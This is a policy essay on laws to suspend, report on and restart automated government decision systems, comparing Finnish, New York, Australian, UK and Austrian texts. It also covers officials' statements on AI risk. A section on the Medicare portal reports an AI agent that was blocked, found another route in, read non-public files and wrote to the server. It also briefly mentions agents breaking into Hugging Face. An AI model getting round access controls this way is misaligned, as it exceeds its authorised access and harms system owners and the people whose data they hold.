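Mushkani proposes a "right to override" for the automated systems that control traffic lights, electricity grids and heating in public buildings. Despite the name, it mainly concerns pausing a system's normal way of operating, not replacing its result in one person's case. The length of the pause depends on who orders it:

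| Who can act | Reason | Maximum pause |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| Designated municipal official | A measure of fairness, access or service crosses its limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

This arrangement handles uncertain evidence sensibly. An engineer can act quickly on little information because the pause is short, while a longer pause requires more deliberation. The arrangement also gives people outside the organisation a formal role, which almost none of the laws in Perez's survey do.

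One of Mushkani's measures compares the rate of harm in a protected group with the rate among everyone else. Suppose carers account for 20,000 of the invented agency's 200,000 monthly cases, and for 1,000 of its 4,000 errors:

- Error rate for carers: 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5 percent
- Error rate for others: 3,000 ÷ 180,000 = 1.67 percent
- Ratio: 5 ÷ 1.67 = 3

Mushkani's illustrative limit is 1.2, so a ratio of 3 would trigger a pause. The overall error rate of 2 percent would not have revealed the problem. But the agency can calculate the ratio only if it has people regularly recheck a sample of decisions.

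When a limit is crossed, the city switches to a fallback it has already tested. Traffic lights return to a fixed schedule that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. In Mushkani's simulation, this cut the median pedestrian's wait from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and added an average of 6 seconds to vehicle delays. In a simulated electricity shortage, the original controller cut off protected customers, such as people with medical needs, at 5.61 times the rate of everyone else. The fallback reduced this to 0.69 times. It cut the same total amount of power, so other customers lost more than twice as much electricity as before.

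These results come from simulations with invented data, so they do not show how the scheme would work in a real city. The comparison with benefits is also limited, because traffic lights can return to a fixed schedule in seconds, but an agency cannot produce hundreds of trained caseworkers that quickly. It would need to keep some staff in practice at deciding cases by hand, which would use up part of the savings from automation.

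### Starting again

Someone also has to decide when a system may run again. If nobody sets conditions for restarting it, an agency may turn it back on without fixing the fault, or a useful system may stay off because nobody wants responsibility for the decision. Perez found that current AI laws contain almost nothing about restarting systems.

The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX is a better model. The agency made the plane's return depend on fixing the danger, not on a set date or the end of every crash investigation. In November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had reviewed the changes and new pilot training, the FAA lifted the ban and specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. Anthropic's withdrawn models also came back in stages, after the company trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government.

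Perez recommends that an emergency order against an AI system state its reasons, set out the conditions for resuming, and name who can certify that they have been met. It should also expire after a short period unless the authority shows that it is still necessary. Automatic expiry protects people who depend on the system, but it also lets a faulty system restart if the regulator runs out of time. The aviation approach requires the operator to prove that the fault is gone. That seems better for a system that raises debts, where delay does little harm to the people affected. An expiry date is easier to defend for a system that pays people, especially if the fallback is slow.

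The invented agency could test its repaired system by running it on new cases without issuing its decisions. Staff would decide a random sample of those cases themselves, then compare the results. If they found no errors in 600 sampled cases, the agency could be about 95 percent confident that the system's error rate was below 0.5 percent. It could then let the system approve straightforward claims before letting it refuse any.

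The backlog creates pressure to skip these tests. After a six-month stop, staff processing 50,000 cases a month would need 18 months to clear the 900,000 waiting cases, even if the repaired system handled all the new ones. Managers responsible for the backlog have a strong reason to declare the system fixed, so someone else should certify the repair.

The agency also has to deal with the 22,800 wrong decisions that were never successfully appealed. If it kept the original data, it can run old cases through the repaired system and have staff check any whose result changes. Otherwise, most of the people affected would have no way of knowing that the agency had found the fault.

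## How would a law tie permission to automate to reporting and shutdown?

A law could let an agency automate decisions only while the agency reports on the system and someone outside the project can suspend it. If the reports stopped, the permission would lapse and the agency would return to its fallback process. Finland and New York have enacted parts of this arrangement, and bills in Australia, the UK and Austria contain other parts, but none of the five has them all.

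Permission to automate, reporting and shutdown powers each do little alone. A law that only gives permission, such as section 6A of Australia's social security legislation, settles who legally makes a decision but doesn't stop a faulty program from running for years.

A duty to report does not by itself give anyone the power to act. The Dutch National Ombudsman published the essential facts about the childcare benefits affair in August 2017, but the all-or-nothing rule stayed in force for another two years. Australia's new privacy duty has a similar limit, because an agency can comply by accurately describing a bad system. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) warns that organisations may face civil penalties if their privacy policies do not disclose automated decisions.

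A shutdown power by itself may never be used, because its holder does not know when to act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cleared Robodebt in 2017 after a senior official had misled the investigation. A power to suspend the scheme would have made no difference, since the Ombudsman saw no reason to use it.

The outside body uses the agency's reports to decide when to act, and the agency has a reason to keep sending them because it would lose its permission to automate if it stopped.

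### Finland names the officials responsible

Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of what they do. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis, partly because it was unclear which official was responsible for them. Parliament responded with amendments to two general laws on public administration, in force since May 2023.

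An authority may now automate a case that needs no individual consideration, or one where an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes models that learn their rules from old cases. In general, people must also be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct the decision, and the authority must state in the decision that it was automated.

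Before a Finnish authority starts using an automated system, it must formally decide to deploy it and identify the responsible officials in that decision. It must also document and test the process, monitor its quality and have a procedure for handling errors. In Michigan, the court could not establish which director of the unemployment agency had heard a lawyer's warning about MiDAS. A Finnish deployment decision would at least show who had taken responsibility for the system.

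The rules created no new outside body with the power to shut a system down. Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman and Chancellor of Justice can investigate, criticise and prosecute officials, but they cannot switch a system off. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority can ban the processing of personal data. Otherwise, Finland relies on the named officials to stop a faulty system. They have a reason to do so because they are personally responsible, but this may also tempt them to hide a fault they approved.

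### New York ties shutdown to a finding of bias

As signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2024, New York's LOADinG Act barred state agencies from using automated systems for public assistance, or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without ongoing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained to use it and have authority to change its decisions.

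Agencies also had to assess each system before using it and at least every two years afterwards, and send the results to the governor and the leaders of the legislature. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using both the system and the information it had produced.

This is the clearest link between reporting and shutdown in any of the five texts, because a finding of bias triggers the stop without a regulator having to decide whether to act. But bias is a narrow trigger. If the invented benefits agency's errors fell evenly on every group, an assessment might find no bias, and the agency could carry on whether it made 4,000 errors a month or 40,000. Two years is also a long interval, since an agency that introduced a fault just after one assessment could, at 4,000 errors a month, make 96,000 wrong decisions before the next.

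The agency is also responsible for the assessment that could end its own project, so it has a reason to look for bias gently.

Amendments in early 2025 appear to have narrowed the act considerably and focused it on disclosing tools used in employment decisions and keeping an inventory of AI systems. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as a model than as a guide to what New York agencies must do now.

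### Australia granted the permission first

In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider legislation to create "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (Recommendation 17.1). Under this framework, people would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2), but neither recommendation included a power to stop a system.

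Kate Chaney told parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations but not carried them out, in a speech reported by The Medical Republic. The recommendations only asked the government to "consider" reform, so accepting them did not commit it to changing the law. The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation in January 2025.

In July 2026 the Australian government included a framework for automated decisions among its AI safety priorities (Carolino, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, 2026). The Attorney-General would lead the work, and iTnews quoted its aim as "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making". In September a spokesperson said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable" (*Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*, Kate Chaney MP's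 website, 2026).

By then, Parliament had already allowed the head of the disability insurance agency to automate discretionary decisions. That law includes some reporting duties, but the general framework, including any outside supervisor, is still to come. It is harder to impose new conditions on an agency once it has built a system and moved its staff elsewhere.

### The Chaney bill

Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would set one standard for the whole federal government, with human oversight and overrides for high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems.

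According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks parliament, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. It would also attach conditions to permissions to automate in other laws, rather than grant new ones. This is practical for Australia because Parliament would not have to amend dozens of statutes one by one. The bill's effect on the disability scheme, whose own law expressly permits automated discretion, would depend on the exceptions for discretionary judgements.

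The bill is based on Chaney's (2026) policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*. Chaney wanted the framework to cover fixed-rule programs because the government's existing policy on responsible AI does not cover most automated systems, including Robodebt and the aged-care tool. Agencies would publish the results of tests before launch and, with limited exceptions, the weights a system gives to different factors. For high-risk decisions, an external reviewer could decide the case by hand instead of using the same tool again.

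Chaney called independent oversight one of the most important requirements and suggested the Ombudsman as overseer. She asked for "adequate resourcing and powers", but her proposal for the overseer does not mention suspending a system. The Ombudsman already investigates and makes recommendations, and the health department merely "noted" his main recommendation on the aged-care tool. The register would give him better information, but without a further power, an agency could still merely note what he recommends.

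The government is unlikely to support the bill, as the article on Kate Chaney MP's website acknowledges. Her main condition for the government's alternative is that it must be mandatory (*Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail*, 2026).

### The Clement-Jones bill

The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* is a private member's bill that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced in September 2024. It has the most detailed reporting duties of the three bills. Before using a system, a public authority in England or Wales would have to:

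- complete an impact assessment that includes a bias test and outside scrutiny of the system's accuracy
- complete a transparency record that explains why and how it will use the system
- announce on a public register that the system will make or contribute to decisions
- arrange to give affected people a personalised explanation

It would have to publish the assessment and the record within 30 days of completing them and update both whenever the system's functions or scope changed.

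Several provisions would produce evidence that was missing in earlier disputes. Systems would have to keep logs, which authorities would normally hold for at least five years. When an official makes the final decision, the log would show whether they followed the system's recommendation. In the Austrian AMS case, counsellors were allowed to depart from the jobseeker scores, and such a log would have shown how often they did.

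Another clause would forbid an authority from using a system if contracts, technical barriers or intellectual property prevented it from assessing individual results or overall performance. The authority could no longer tell a claimant that the supplier's trade secrets kept it from checking her case, because the clause would prohibit it from using such a system.

An independent service would hear challenges to a decision or to a whole "class of decisions". A challenge to a class could help people who never complained, provided the service could order redress for everyone in the class, but the bill doesn't specify whether it has that power.

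The bill gives no one outside the authority the power to suspend a system. One of its principles for staff is that mechanisms should exist to override, repair or decommission AI systems that risk undue harm, but the bill does not specify who would use these mechanisms or when.

Its exemptions are also wide. It would cover only systems developed or procured from six months after it passed, so older ones could continue unchanged. It would also exclude national security and systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas" in a way that people could do by hand and fully understand. The better reading is that this last exemption would not cover Robodebt, because Robodebt treated a person's average income as proof of a debt. But a government could have argued that it did, since dividing a salary by 26 to get that average is simple arithmetic. A clearer exemption would avoid the argument.

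The bill had its third reading in the House of Lords in February 2025, and by that September the UK Parliament listed it as being in the Commons. Private members' bills normally lapse when a parliamentary session ends, so this one, from the 2024–26 session, would probably have to start again.

### Austria's draft section 18a

Austria's government wants to add automated decisions to the General Administrative Procedure Act, the default code for matters from building permits to social assistance. Draft section 18a would let authorities issue binding decisions that no person had reviewed. Other provisions would let official chatbots accept what someone types as a formal submission. epicenter.works, which is campaigning against the draft, describes four safeguards in it:

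- traceability
- a testing phase
- the ability to intervene
- ongoing checks

The act would leave it to the highest authority responsible for each subject to list, by regulation, the kinds of case that may be automated. That authority could be a federal minister, a state government or, for local matters, the council of one of about 2,092 municipalities. The body that wants to automate could therefore grant itself permission, even for sensitive cases such as social assistance.

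A person would have two weeks to challenge an automated decision, while the authority would have up to two months to revoke it on its own initiative. In some cases the authority could cite a "systemic" error without identifying one in that particular decision. The campaigners object that the state would have longer to correct its mistakes than the people affected would have to challenge them.

The complaint about the draft's deadlines is fair, but the power to revoke decisions over a systemic error is one of its better ideas. Once an authority had found a faulty rule, it could correct every affected decision without waiting for each person to appeal. The danger is that it could also take away benefits people had received because of the error. Austrian law already lets authorities withdraw decisions that gave nobody a right, which covers many refusals, so the new power may matter most to people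 who received something.

The campaigners also object that the draft treats language models like older programs that follow fixed rules. Shortly before the parliamentary debate, the government's AI assistant, ida, named a minister who does not exist. The four safeguards do not settle the older question of whether an official had "decisive influence" over the result.

epicenter.works believes, with some caution, that no other European country plans to automate so broadly. Finland's rules also apply across most of the administration, but they limit the program to rules that people have written. A similar sentence in section 18a would remove much of the objection to it.

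The government presented the draft in March 2026, received 35 submissions and turned it into a government bill. As of September, the bill was waiting for debate in parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee that autumn and winter.

### The five texts compared

The table shows what each text provides. Courts can also intervene in all five places, and data protection authorities can do so in Finland, Austria and the UK.

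| | What may be automated | Who must be told | New outside power to suspend | Trigger for stopping | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (2023) | Cases needing no individual judgement, under human-written rules | The person and the public | None | None fixed | Free request for correction |
| New York (as signed in 2024) | Decisions under meaningful human review | Governor, legislature and public | None; the agency must stop itself | An assessment finds bias | Agency stops using the system's output |
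| Chaney bill | What other laws permit, generally excluding discretion | The person and the public | None in the published summaries | None in the published summaries | Internal and external review |
| Clement-Jones bill | Systems open to scrutiny | The person and the public | None | Barriers prevent scrutiny | Independent service, including for classes of decisions |
| Austrian draft | Cases that the responsible authority lists | No public report among the four safeguards | None | None fixed | Two weeks to challenge; two months to revoke |

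Almost none of the laws in the table let an outside body suspend a system. Legislators have been much more willing to make agencies describe their systems than to let anyone else stop them. Australia has not yet published the text of its promised framework, so the comparison does not include it.

### The invented agency under two of the bills

Suppose again that 3,000 of the invented agency's 4,000 monthly errors come from one misreading of the statute. The agency discovers the misreading after six months, when 18,000 people have received wrong decisions because of it.

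Under the Clement-Jones bill, outside experts might catch the misreading before launch if they compare the program with the statute as well as with its own specification. If they miss it, the personalised explanation gives each person a chance to notice. When 5 percent appeal successfully, 900 people get the right result. One person could also ask the independent service to consider the whole class of decisions, and the logs should identify the other 17,100 people. But if the service takes four months and the agency keeps the system running, another 12,000 people receive the same wrong decision.

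Under the Austrian draft, each person has two weeks to spot the misreading. After six months, most have missed the deadline. Because the error is systemic, the agency can revoke decisions from the last two months, about 6,000 of the 18,000. The other 12,000 people depend on older powers to reopen their cases. If the misreading also gave some people too much, the agency could use the same two-month power to revoke those decisions.

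Neither bill would let an outsider make the agency take the affected cases out of the system while it checks.

### What a complete clause would need

A law that combined permission, reporting and shutdown would have to require reports that an outside body could act on. Suppose the invented agency's staff must recheck 1,000 randomly chosen decisions a month and send the results to a supervisor, who independently rechecks some of them. The law sets an alarm to go off at 16 or more errors. At the agency's true error rate of 2 percent, the alarm would go off in about 84 percent of months. If the rate were only 1 percent, it would still go off by chance in about 5 percent of months.

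Because of those false alarms, one bad month should start an investigation, not stop the system. Two bad months in a row would be much stronger evidence of a problem, since a system with a 1 percent error rate would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of producing them in any given two months. After a second bad month, the supervisor would have to suspend the affected part of the system or publish reasons for leaving it on. The supervisor would also need the power to act sooner if a fault threatened someone's home or income.

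The law also has to say what happens when an agency doesn't report. It could suspend the agency's permission to issue automated refusals and debts until the report arrived but let payments continue, which would penalize the agency without affecting most claimants. This would be more careful than voiding every later decision, because then one late report could invalidate 196,000 correct decisions a month, including payments that people live on.

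Before receiving permission to automate, the agency would have to show that its fallback worked. It would also have to keep the data needed to rerun old cases, so that if a fault was found, the people already harmed by it could be helped. The same clause could include Perez's proposals for time limits and restart conditions.

### Defence and security

Most of these safeguards do not cover national security. The Clement-Jones bill exempts it outright, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Secrecy makes a public register impractical, but a government could still report to a parliamentary committee that meets in private.

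*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting requirement for offensive cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each attack and could affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising one, the government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to classified material. The notice would describe the target and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible and considered whether the likely harm was proportionate. The committee would later publish a redacted finding.

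They illustrate the gap with Stuxnet, a cyber weapon discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. They say that no congressional committee was briefed before it was used, and that the public learned of it from journalists.

Malik and colleagues then examined oversight bodies in six democracies: the UK, the US, India, Germany, France and Australia. Five of the six can receive classified material in private session, but at most one, in the US, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today. The laws that give committees access to secrets often bar them from looking at particular operations. Australia's law excludes past, current and planned operations. In the UK, the committee can consider an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is not ongoing, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government.

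Even the American result has a large gap, because it covers intelligence operations but not military ones. The Pentagon has to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture people, but it reports on offensive cyber operations in a quarterly briefing. To check their reading of the statutes, Malik and colleagues had three instances of a language model classify the six bodies separately. All three classified only the US committees as clearly able to receive such a notice. This is weak confirmation, because instances of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and Malik and colleagues say it does not replace a second human coder.

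The suggested reform borrows from Canada, where a minister can block review of an ongoing security activity but must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. The reform would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. This duty would have to apply as soon as the government authorised a weapon. If it applied only once officials had completed an internal finding on responsibility, they could avoid it by never completing one.

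The proposal provides for reporting but not shutdown. The committee could not halt an operation, and the attack might already be over three days after authorisation. Reporting is still better than having no record, but it holds officials to account afterwards and may not protect anyone at the time.

The model might work better for a security system that runs for years, such as one that screens visa applicants. A closed committee could receive the system's error rates each month, and suspending the system would not interrupt an attack halfway through. Officials could interview applicants in the ordinary way instead.

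### Cost, delay and paperwork

The complete clause would cost the invented agency some money. Rechecking 1,000 decisions a month at half an hour each would take 500 hours, or the work of three or four full-time staff, compared with more than 650 if the agency spent half an hour on every decision. Keeping trained staff ready for the fallback would cost more than the rechecking.

Chaney acknowledges that a large number of reviews could burden the government, and suggests that some low-risk decisions may not need review rights. This makes sense for an automatic Medicare rebate, for example, where a mistake is small and easy to correct. It would be a poor rule for small debts, which can add up to a large injustice when an agency issues hundreds of thousands of them.

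Delay can also harm people. If caseworkers would make 6,000 errors a month and the system would make 4,000, each month spent waiting for permission to automate means 2,000 extra wrong decisions. A law can reduce this harm by letting an agency automate approvals first, since a wrong approval usually costs the state money rather than the claimant, while tests on refusals continue.

Officials may also learn to produce impressive documents about bad systems. Canada's directive creates this risk because it rewards departments for describing safeguards. Malik and colleagues offer a useful answer from intelligence oversight, which is to question several technical staff. It is harder for several people to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to invent a written assurance. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight.

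In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman's investigators would have had a good chance of discovering that income averaging was the problem if they had interviewed the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice.

### A regulator that never acts

Any regulator may hesitate to suspend a service that people depend on, particularly if the government funds the regulator and wants the service to continue. Political scientists distinguish between patrols, in which overseers look for problems in an agency themselves, and alarms, in which they wait for someone who has been harmed to report it. McCubbins and Schwartz, cited by Malik and colleagues, argued that legislators prefer alarms because patrols are expensive.

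People affected by automated systems raise the alarm too rarely, because each person sees only their own case. Monthly samples would make routine inspections take less work by showing the supervisor where to look. If the supervisor also had to publish its reasons for leaving a system on, the public could see when it had failed to act, although a determined supervisor could still write a weak excuse every month.

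A regulator may also stop a system that a court later clears, as happened with Austria's AMS. A law cannot prevent such mistakes, but it can limit the harm they do by allowing short, partial suspensions with a quick appeal.

### Does existing administrative law suffice?

The UK government opposed the Clement-Jones bill, arguing that other measures already covered the bill's concerns. In the December 2024 debate reported in Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*, the minister, Baroness Jones, pointed to the mandatory transparency standard and to a data bill that would require human involvement to be "meaningful". Clement-Jones called this "a dangerous confidence". He said that the government had published only six transparency records since the standard began, and that councils had given fraud risk scores to 540,000 people, including housing benefit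 claimants.

The government has since published many more records, but the data law it promised as a safeguard also loosened the rules on solely automated decisions.

The argument for relying on existing law in Australia is that Robodebt was already illegal and a court challenge eventually forced the government to concede. On this view, more rules would not have helped, because the officials who withheld legal advice could have withheld reports too. Chaney disagrees, arguing that administrative law was clearly insufficient because it did not prevent the scheme.

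A reporting duty fails if it depends on the honesty of the people running the system. But some evidence about Robodebt came from outside the two departments, in about 29 tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. If the law had required the tribunal to send those decisions to a supervisor, and required the method to be suspended after 20 of them, the averaging could have stopped two and a half years before *Amato*.

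## How have officials' public statements on AI risk been received?

Legislators are more likely to restrict automated systems if they and their voters think the systems are dangerous. Much of what they hear about the danger comes from other officials, who have warned of catastrophe, told people not to worry, or blamed a machine when something went wrong. Critics have mostly attacked the evidence behind the warnings, and have faulted some of the reassurances for promising more than the law does. Experiments suggest that warnings of catastrophe do not distract people from AI's present harms. People also seem to blame an official advised by an algorithm about as much as one advised by another source.

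### Clifford's two years

In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was helping the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up an AI taskforce, gave an interview to the broadcaster TalkTV. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that he thought AI could in two years be behind advances that "kill many humans". He wanted global regulation of the companies that make AI, and called even the short-term risks "pretty scary".

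Clifford cited as evidence what he believed people could already do with AI. "You can use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons", he said, or to launch large cyberattacks. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* also reported, as many headlines did not, that he had put the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning among the more aggressive forecasts.

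Clifford then said that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, prime minister's adviser warns*. He had been describing what AI might make possible, but the headlines read like a forecast of deaths. By June 2025, no publicly known AI-designed weapon or AI-run cyberattack had killed large numbers of people. That does not refute a claim about capability, which is hard to check unless the person making it names a test.

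The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) reported that Clifford spoke hours before Sunak left for Washington to seek cooperation on AI. Sunak announced an international AI safety summit during that trip and hosted it in November. He had already announced the taskforce in April, so the interview cannot explain that part of his policy.

### Von der Leyen's "next year"

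Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a bolder forecast at an EU budget conference on 20 May 2025. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year". The longer extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* shows she was arguing for a budget that could respond quickly to new technology.

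The Commission disclosed, after a lengthy process, that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies sell AI systems or the chips that run them. In November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The scientists also feared that the Commission was feeding a speculative bubble and undermining its own ability to regulate these companies, The National (2025) reported. More than 200 people had signed the letter within a week.

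The scientists were right that the evidence was poor, and the Commission could have asked its own Joint Research Centre instead of relying on chief executives. But von der Leyen's forecast could still have been right. AI systems improved very quickly in 2026, though people can still disagree about whether they "approach human reasoning" because she never said how to judge that.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two of the critics, argue in *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* that speculation of this kind ends up in policy. They point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capability. The Commission published that plan a month before the speech, so the speech did not cause it. On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists published their letter, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which has since postponed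 the AI Act's high-risk duties. Expecting human-level reasoning within a year could have been a reason to apply those duties sooner.

### Was Senator Murphy being played?

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted what it believed to be the first documented large cyberattack to run with little human involvement. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it said had used its Claude model against about 30 targets. US Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded by calling for tougher regulation, and Reed's *'Wake the F Up. This Is Going to Destroy Us'* (2025) takes its title from his response.

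Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that the senator was being manipulated. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run. Regulatory capture is when an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Donald Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

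LeCun had a point about the evidence, since the public account of the attack came mainly from a company with an interest in how governments regulate AI. But the company's account could still be true, and LeCun had an interest too, because Meta published open models.

The senator was also unlikely to be easily fooled by AI companies. According to Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, he had accused leading AI companies in June 2025 of a "fraud" on the American people and dismissed "any talk about ethical or moral AI" as whitewash. He could still have accepted Anthropic's report too quickly, but he was not repeating the industry's position.

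Congress had passed no general AI safety law by October 2026. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, the senator blamed this on the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that technology companies were spending on American politics. He was no less critical in September 2026, when he said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that alarm had by then spread to both parties, after OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

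### Albanese and the Medicare portal

On 24 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told journalists in New York that "an artificial intelligence agent has infiltrated an Australian Government website". According to the transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI staff had used an internal model to research spending on medicine. A statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent found another way in, read non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said investigators had found no sign that it had reached personal information.

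He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had then emailed a public mailbox. Documents later tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show what happened during the delay.

| Period in 2026 | State of knowledge | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach, as far as the records show | 54 |
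| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told the government | 29 |
| 10 to 24 September | The government had the email but the public did not know | 14 |

OpenAI therefore accounted for 83 of the 97 days. But Services Australia, which runs the portal, took almost 36 hours to notice an email in a mailbox meant for warnings about security flaws. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

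Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly, where he called for international standards on AI. A journalist asked whether he had timed the disclosure of the breach to suit that campaign, and he said he had been establishing the facts. The tabled documents partly support his answer, since his office had known about the breach for only about five days. They also show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first.

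Experts mostly accepted the warning and criticised the government for being late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) quoted Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney as saying, "Currently, we have no federal oversight of AI models." She wanted testers to examine the steps an agent takes as well as whether it completes its task. JawaPos' *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026) reported that Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch called for basic rules for technology companies.

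On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it "better to inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting.

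### Blaming the agent

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", and an OpenAI spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend". Both statements focus on what the software did, but people made the choices that led to the breach. OpenAI's staff ran a model without the safeguards its public products usually have and gave it internet access. The government kept an old portal online with a flaw that let an outsider give the server instructions without a password. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that the government might never have discovered it without the email.

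Albanese did not excuse OpenAI by blaming the agent. His cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said in November that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A rapid review by government agencies suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. A court trying that offence could judge the company's precautions without deciding what the model intended.

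On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, refusing independent checks or breaching safety duties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On reporting, the review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This was weaker than headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) implied. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

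The opposition welcomed the safeguards but did not want them to stifle innovation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would have the skills to test the models. OpenAI itself will probably face no penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

The breach influenced the government's plan for AI standards legislation, but the government was already preparing the legislation before it knew about the breach. Even so, it announced a regulator 47 days after disclosing the breach, which Albanese called "minor" in its direct effects. By contrast, Australia's promised framework for automated government decisions was still unfinished more than three years after the Robodebt inquiry reported. The two problems need different laws, because a regulator of AI companies could penalise OpenAI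 for hiding a breach but might have no power over a benefits agency that misreads a statute.

### Reassurances

Trump went furthest in playing down the need for rules, saying in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. His claim was about a person and gave no evidence about how AI systems behave. By contrast, more than 20 countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed a call that month for human control of the most advanced models. Trump used his UN speech to attack calls to slow AI down, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

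On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Even an able president can act only on information that reaches the White House. Albanese took the Medicare breach seriously once he knew about it, but his office did not have the information for nine days.

Australian ministers defended automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). Edward Santow and his colleagues disputed the government's assurances about routine claims and unchanged review rights. Those assurances do not bind a later minister, who can use any power the law grants.

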